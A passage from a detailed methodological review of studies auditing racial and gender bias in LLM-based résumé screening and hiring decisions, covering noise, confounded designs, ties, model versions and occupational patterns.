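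|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.52 |

Yes/no answers have the same problem. If a model randomly accepts an application 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs contain at least one disagreement 47% of the time. An auditor who compares the two figures will wrongly conclude that names change the decision.

The remedy is to compare the spread among six groups' scores with the spread that randomness alone would produce among six scores. The researchers estimated the model's randomness from repeated identical requests. With the original comparison, 32 of 40 results were above the level expected from noise. With the corrected one, 10 were, and those came from cases in which the model's repeated answers varied so little that the noise level was close to zero.

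They also ran a randomization test, which doesn't need an estimate of the noise. They shuffled the group labels among each profile's six scores thousands of times and checked how often the shuffled labels gave group averages as far apart as the real ones. The test has to use group averages because shuffling the labels never changes a profile's highest and lowest scores.

Four of the 34 combinations of model, field and instructions showed a significant difference after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. This fits the small rating advantage that Vohra and Ravikiran found, but the two results aren't fully independent because they share some hiring profiles. The differences were also smaller than the design could reliably detect, and estimates that reach significance in such cases tend to be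 too large.

### When the groups receive different applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also report a mistake in their own study. They had the models rate some of the hiring applications again under two paraphrases of the instructions, but the groups being compared received different applications. Under the first paraphrase, Black names scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than white names (interval 0.22 to 0.42). That would have been the largest racial gap in the hiring results, and in the opposite direction from the gap under the original wording.

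The researchers had matched names to applications in a repeating pattern, which they describe only briefly. A simple version shows how such a pattern can go wrong. The 12 applications and 40 names are numbered from zero and paired by going down both lists together, returning to the top of each list after reaching its end. Application 0 gets names 0, 12, 24 and 36, then 8, 20 and 32. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by four, every name it gets has a number divisible by four. If the names repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, application 0 always has a white name. Each race still appears equally often overall, so counting the names would not reveal the problem.

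| Instructions | Black names, average rating | White names, average rating | Gap | Gap due to different applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First paraphrase, names reassigned | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second paraphrase, names reassigned | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

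The last column comes from the ratings the same applications received under the original instructions. It accounts for the whole gap under both paraphrases. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the paraphrases changed the gap by only −0.01 and −0.02. They then reran the experiment with every application divided equally among the groups, and the changes were 0.01 and −0.01.

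The raw gap was almost the same under both paraphrases, but the first analysis gave −0.32 for one and 0.01 for the other, probably because only one of the two calculations adjusted for differences between applications. An outlier among several similar results is worth checking against the raw averages.

An auditor can catch this error before sending any requests by counting how often each group appears with each application. If the applications already have baseline scores, the average should be the same for every group. Adjusting for the application in the analysis also helps, unless each application appears with only one group, because the analysis then can't separate the effect of the group from that of the application.

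With the error corrected, two paraphrases of a short instruction made no detectable difference. This result is little evidence about the effect of the long company descriptions that had widened the gaps in the audit by Karvonen and Marks.

### What a tie means

In every ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed the models to give equal ranks to applications of equal priority. The models tied the applications every time when they differed only in the race suggested by the names, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. They never tied applications that differed in quality. The ties were therefore not specific to race, and they were consistent with the instructions.

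Lukk treated ties as invalid answers, and Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing an order may have caused part of his reversal. His data make this unlikely. Models returned ties in 6.8% of the transparent lists that varied race but only 0.06% of the disguised ones. By Vohra and Ravikiran's own calculation, the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in the disguised lists (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050). Counting ties as valid lowered Lukk's overall estimate only from 0.067 to 0.065.

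Models often recognize a transparent audit as a test of bias, which might also lead to ties. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models usually described the transparent lists as bias tests and almost never described the disguised lists that way. But they described lists that varied only a hobby or neighborhood as bias tests just as often as the transparent lists. Because every list of identical applications was also recognizable as a test, the study cannot show whether the ties came from the identical applications or from the models recognizing the test.

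The multiple-choice question apparently prompted the models to call lists fairness tests by offering that answer. The models chose it for 70% of the disguised lists and 74% of the placebo lists, which contained no difference in race or gender. Without the placebo lists, the 70% figure would have suggested that the disguise had failed.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), another September preprint, compared forced choices with choices that allowed ties. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They signaled background without using names, by adding a section on community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. Nine fairly small open models compared each version with the original résumé, in both orders.

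When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs. When it forbade them, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first and also tended to prefer résumés with the extra section. In forced choices against an Anglo résumé, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious because it disappears when ties are allowed. A forced choice does exaggerate the ratio, since every choice one candidate loses goes to the other. A split of 44% to 56% fails the four-fifths rule, and if the 0.39 comes from head-to-head choices, the split was about 28% to 72%. The same models look much less biased when each version competes against the résumé without the extra section. Versions that suggested an ethnic background won 58.8% to 63.4% of those choices, and versions with a neutral section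 won 64.8%, so the lowest ratio is 0.91.

Still, position alone can't produce a gap between groups if each pair appears in both orders, so something in the text must have influenced the forced choices. It could have been the background the text suggested or the particular activities it mentioned, because the researchers wrote only two versions for each background at each level of clarity.

When the models scored each résumé separately from 0 to 100, Chen and Xiao could rule out a shared difference of more than 0.13 points between the minority and Anglo versions, which supports the view that any preference was slight. Their yes/no results are less useful because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

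Other preprints suggest that models don't always tie when they can. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored the two responses equally in about 67% of pairs when it scored them separately. When it compared them directly, it nearly always picked one, even though the prompt allowed ties. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, also allowed ties when 18 models compared résumés with cues to ethnicity and gender. They still found systematic gaps favoring cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Their cues included the languages a candidate spoke, which a model might treat as a skill, whereas Chen and Xiao gave every candidate the same language.

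A forced answer can also suggest a bias that the model's explanation doesn't support. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the answers eight models chose on bias tests with the reasons they gave. In 31.2% of cases, the answer looked biased but the reasons did not, while the reverse happened in only 3.0%. Forcing an answer could explain this imbalance, but so could explanations that omit the real cause of a choice, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

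A tie is the right answer for identical applications, but it is little evidence of how a model would choose between two different people. A tie between résumés that differ in irrelevant details is better evidence of indifference, though it can hide a weak preference. Suppose a model declares a tie in 95% of pairs and chooses the minority candidate in 28% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives minority candidates a 48.9% share, which looks almost neutral. If an employer has one interview left and forces a choice, the share could fall to 28%. If the employer's software breaks ties by taking the first candidate on the list, the order will decide most cases. An auditor should report how often the model declares a tie and which candidates it chooses otherwise, then test the employer's own tie-breaking rule.

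## What a single average gap leaves out, 2026

An employer that buys a screening tool gets one version of one model and uses it to fill particular jobs. A well-controlled audit may have tested a different version. The average gap it found may also be near zero because large gaps in opposite directions cancel, or because the model doesn't distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

### Fourteen models, one design

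Most earlier audits used their own prompts and jobs, so nobody could tell whether differences in their results came from the models or the study designs. Gao and colleagues tested different models with the same design, which followed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. The two applications in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The models answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone screen for a real entry-level job.

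The table lists the models in order of the release dates the researchers give. The gap is the acceptance rate for Black names minus the rate for white names, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of the 24,024 pairs in which the two names got different answers.

| Model | Accepted | Gap | 95% interval | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
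| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −2.12 | −2.43 to −1.82 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.73 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.87 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01 | 2.51 to 3.50 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.94 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.40 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.73 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 0.16 | −0.27 to 0.61 | 11.7% |
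| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04 | 0.66 to 1.42 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.75 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04 | 0.73 to 1.32 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 0.14 | −0.21 to 0.48 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.87 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60 | 1.29 to 1.91 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names, and all 13 newer models leaned toward Black names. Nine of those 13 gaps were significant, and seven remained so after a correction for 14 tests.

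Only pairs in which the two names got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted just the white name in 953 pairs and just the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. The researchers used McNemar's test, which showed that a fair coin would almost never split the 1,396 differing pairs so unevenly.

GPT-3.5-turbo also accepted the largest share of applicants, which makes its gap look smaller than it is. It rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names. In Neumark's bell-curve model, that corresponds to a shift of 0.13 standard deviations in perceived merit, compared with 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose gap is larger in percentage points. If GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted half of the applicants, the same shift would have produced a gap of about 5 points.

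Because the model is lenient, the gap could also come from unequal spread. A spread 10% wider for Black names would be enough to produce the whole gap without any penalty for those names. An auditor could check this by telling the model to be stricter and seeing whether the gap persists.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training likely caused the change of direction, first pushing models toward minority names and later toward neutrality. They didn't test this, and the pattern rests on a single older model from one developer. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) also point to alignment training in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. They conclude that it makes these traits matter more, which would fit the move toward Black names but not the later return to neutrality.

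Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and take this as a sign of a common mechanism. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models tested on both, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the newer models, then, an audit of one trait is a poor guide to the other. For example, Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favor of women but no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap.

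### Which version gave the answer

The evidence for a reversal depends on which version of GPT-3.5 Gao and colleagues tested. They call it GPT-3.5-turbo and date it to May 2023, but that name has covered several snapshots. Armstrong and colleagues used one from November 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. If the name pointed to the January 2024 snapshot when Gao and colleagues ran their audit, their only 2023 model was actually from 2024. Gaebler and colleagues found that this snapshot rated Black applicants higher than white ones, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found, though the two audits used different materials and answer formats.

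The row for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a similar problem. The researchers date the model to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it. That date fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, so readers can't be sure which of the two models produced the 0.70-point gap.

Even an exact snapshot name doesn't determine everything that can change an answer. Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini, so its near-zero gap applies only to the model without reasoning. They also accessed the models through three hosting services. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applications in the race audit but 45% in the gender audit, although both supposedly used the same prompt and the same kind of profiles. Most of the other models had nearly equal rates in both audits. With tens of thousands of answers in each audit, the 32-point difference is too large to be chance, but it could come from a change of host, a limit on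 answer length, or an error in extracting the "yes" or "no". The researchers don't comment on it.

An auditor should therefore record the exact model snapshot, the host, the dates of the requests, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the limit on answer length, and the number of answers discarded for each group. An employer needs the same record for its own system, and a new audit when any of these changes. Otherwise, a vendor could replace the model without renaming the product, and the employer would be relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

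### What temperature zero does not guarantee

Gao and colleagues describe their models' decisions as deterministic because they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word. But the model calculates those probabilities through a long series of rounded sums, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. These tiny differences can change the answer if "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable.

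Other teams checked for this. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, sent every request twice at the equivalent of temperature zero, and the researchers in *Can AI Judge You?* sent each one 20 times. Employers may face more variation than either team did, because they often can't see or control a product's settings. When Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two commercial recruitment platforms in 2026, it found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, as it reports in *Humanless Resources?*

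Suppose a model given the same yes/no request twice answers differently 5% of the time. In 24,024 pairs, about 1,200 would have different answers even if names made no difference. These pairs would favor each group roughly equally often, so they wouldn't bias the average gap, but they would make it hard to tell how many applicants a name had affected.

GPT-oss-120b had an average racial gap of only 0.16 points, but its decisions differed between the two names in 11.7% of pairs. It accepted so few applications that these reversals made up about three in five of the pairs in which it accepted at least one version. The names may have caused the reversals, or the model may have been just as inconsistent under a single name. Sending every application twice under the same name would show how many reversals to expect from noise.

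Twenty identical answers from repeated runs show only that one request gave a stable result on one system at one time, and that result can still be biased.

### Differences that average out

Suppose a model scores 1,000 résumés under two names. 900 résumés get the same score both times, 50 score 10 points higher under the first name, and 50 score 10 points higher under the second. The average gap is zero, and an equivalence test would correctly confirm that it is small, even though switching the name changed the scores of one applicant in ten by 10 points.

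Nghiem and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in summaries, because some employers have a model condense each résumé before a person or another model makes a decision. They took job histories from a set of anonymized résumés and added duties from a US Department of Labor database, which produced 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles, most of them in five versions with different duties. They matched each résumé with up to three real job postings and gave it eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders. The first names came from the 320 in the 2024 hiring and salary audit.

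Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) wrote 982,656 summaries. Each summary was supposed to have three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant fit the job. The models had to refer to applicants neutrally, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, so a later reader would seldom see the name that had influenced the text.

The averages were nearly identical across groups. Average length differed by at most 0.71 tokens, in summaries of about 100 tokens, and average sentiment differed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The factual content also stayed mostly stable.

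The evaluative sentence varied more with the name. Most applicants got nearly the same assessment under every name, but a few got quite different ones, and this pattern was stronger in the three open models. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable but did not consistently favor any group. The researchers call this "symmetric instability" and contrast it with directional bias, which an average gap measures.

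To separate the effect of names from noise, the researchers compared the word overlap between two summaries written under different names with the overlap between two written under the same name. The overlap was slightly lower for different names. This comparison is fair because each side has two summaries, unlike the comparison in the early draft of *AgentFairBench*. The researchers also report the range of a factual-accuracy score across all eight names, but that range needs to be compared with the range across eight runs under one name.

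The comparison can't show that the models were reacting to race or gender, because changing any name changes the prompt, and even a swap between two white men's names might alter a few words of the output. Each set had only one name per group. A second name from the same group in every set would have provided a placebo comparison.

For a scoring audit, the equivalent measure is the share of applicants whose score changes by more than a meaningful amount, compared with the same share in repeated runs. If an auditor publishes only the average gap, readers cannot tell whether names have no effect on the model's output or change it erratically.

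### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Gaps can also cancel out across occupations, in a pattern that an auditor can look for. *Automating inequality?*, a study by Italian and French researchers published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found such a pattern for gender. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, randomly telling the models that the applicant was a man or a woman. The models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries.

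The average gender gap in scores was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). But Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they had an advantage of about the same size. In a hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in the occupations with the fewest women.

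Kline and colleagues had found a similar pattern among human employers, with no significant average gender gap because some companies favored men and others favored women. In both cases, a larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of an average near zero. The average also depends on the occupations the auditor picks. An audit of carpentry and truck driving jobs would find a penalty for women, while an audit of nursing and teaching jobs would find one for men.

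#### Who wrote the résumé

The models wrote different résumés for men and women, so this audit did not vary names alone. El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* reports that, compared with the men's résumés, the women's had 31.1% more terms for language skills and 6.5% more for tasks that don't lead to promotion, but 5.1% fewer associated with ambitious positions. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

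A lower score for women could come from the text or from the stated gender. To separate the two, the researchers changed the stated gender on the same document. Some scores changed, and the wording also affected scores. An applicant who used one of these models to write a résumé could lose points for the text and then more for her gender. A standard name-swap audit would detect only the loss from gender.

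A better-controlled Mexican study supports the occupational pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck driving scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing or primary teaching scored higher when presented as women's.

How the researchers signaled gender also mattered in the *PNAS* study. When they stated it outright, the models suggested salaries that averaged 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name was the only signal, the link between the suggestions and real pay gaps was weaker. Five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Pooling the six models' results would also have hidden this difference.

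#### How far the cancellation goes

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of reactions from outside experts, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that the canceling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They may explain part of it, since a different mix of occupations can change the average. But gaps can't cancel if they all favor women, as they did across all 70 professions in Rozado's audit. The random-résumé audit by An and colleagues found a similar pattern in jobs with many or few women. The models in Rozado's audit did tend to prefer women more strongly in professions with more women, so both sets of results may show the gap shifting toward women as their share of a profession rises, but from different baselines.

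Carrasco Farré also notes that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%. He recommends auditing each occupation separately. That is sensible for an employer that hires for a few jobs, but testing 98 occupations one by one at the 0.05 level would produce about five false alarms. A researcher who expects the gap to follow the share of women can test for that directly:

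gap in an occupation = a + b × (women's share of the occupation − average share)

Here a is the average gap that an ordinary audit reports, and b is how much the gap changes as women's share of an occupation rises. If women gain 2.7% in occupations where they hold about 90% of the jobs and lose 2.7% where they hold about 5%, a is near zero but b is roughly 0.6% for every 10 percentage points. This test detects only patterns the auditor has thought to look for. To detect other variation, the auditor can check whether the gaps differ between occupations by more than sampling error would explain, as with prompt templates.

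### Whether the model can judge candidates

A model that accepts everyone or decides at random has no gap in any occupation and would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio near 1. An auditor therefore has to check that a model responds to qualifications, a property researchers call validity, before crediting it with treating groups equally.

Validity is difficult to measure because people seldom agree on which of two real applicants is better. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing résumés whose correct order is known. Many of the models couldn't consistently pick the better-qualified candidate or reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones. They also selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favoring historically marginalized groups. When a model struggles to recognize the better candidate,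 names, order and wording influence more of its decisions.

*Can AI Judge You?* used the same approach to compare answer formats. It started with 14 job descriptions from the Indian labor market, in fields from software to orthopedic surgery, and GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé for each that met only the stated requirements. The study then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones, in every combination. With the original, that made 15 versions for each job and 210 in all. Fifteen experts reviewed pairs of versions and agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average, so the "correct" answers are good but open to dispute.

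Four open models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) made six kinds of judgment about the résumés: a decision to shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés with ties allowed, and a ranking of four résumés.

#### Scores and pass/fail decisions

The 0-to-100 scores reflected a change in three qualifications most often, followed by the five-point ratings and then the shortlist decisions. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. The model still shortlisted every version every time. An auditor who tested names on those shortlist decisions would have found no gap between names, but also no penalty for missing the job's requirements.

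The scores also help in judging the size of a name effect. Missing three requirements lowered the score by 12.5 points, or about 4 points each. If a name lowered an applicant's score by half a point with this model, the effect would be roughly an eighth of that of missing one requirement.

But the same score could lead to different shortlist decisions depending on the model. The cut-off that best matched each model's scores to its own shortlist decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A résumé with a score of 60 would usually make the shortlist with MiniMax-M3 but not with the other two. An employer that changes models therefore needs to reset its cut-off.

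With the checklist, which covers one qualification at a time, all four models reliably detected added qualifications but varied greatly in detecting removed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

#### Comparing strong and weak résumés

Earlier pairwise audits mostly found position effects between résumés of similar quality. Here, one résumé was clearly stronger, yet all four models chose it significantly more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when listed last.

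When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. The researchers conclude that the weaker one was then more likely to win, but that doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie. If a model chose the stronger résumé 45% of the time, chose the weaker one 20% of the time and declared a tie 35% of the time, the stronger one would still win more often. The position effect is real either way, but the reported figure doesn't show how often it made the weaker résumé win.

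The same study added surnames to the résumés, some from groups that the Indian constitution protects and some from outside those groups. It found no significant average difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one software résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the résumé lost two qualifications, it scored 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Other examples went in the opposite direction. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, and the largest differences among thousands of scores would look dramatic even if they came from noise. The cases are a reason to measure instability, as in the summaries, but they are not evidence of how common it is.

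#### The same qualifications in different words

A model can recognize better candidates fairly well and still be easily swayed by presentation. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao, who had earlier tested ethnic cues in Sydney, created 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. Each candidate had a plain résumé and four rewrites: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with more polished prose, and one with the kind of layout errors that arise when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check rejected 5 of the 510 versions for changing the facts.

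Six small open models scored each résumé separately, so the order of the résumés couldn't affect the results. Llama-3.1-8B did best, giving the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of comparisons. But its decision between two candidates changed in 29.6% of cases when both résumés were rewritten in the same style. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%.

Those changes are not all reversals, because Chen and Xiao also count a move from a tie to a preference, and about a fifth of their pairs had equally qualified candidates. A change can also correct an earlier mistake. Chen and Xiao don't report how often a decision changed when the model scored identical text again, so some of the 29.6% could be noise.

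The format of the instructions also had a large effect. Chat models are designed for input in a particular layout. Gemma-2-2B gave the stronger candidate the higher score 57.6% of the time with the right layout, but only 28.7% of the time with plain text. An auditor who uses plain text by mistake is testing a model that barely works, so the result, whether or not it shows a gap, is of little use to an employer that has set the model up properly.

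A name-swap audit can't detect sensitivity to presentation, because both names appear on the same text. Some real applicants have help with writing, a better template or a file that converts cleanly. If those advantages are more common in one group, a model could still favor that group even if names don't affect its scores. In the same tests of commercial platforms, Privacy International found that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than ones written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information.
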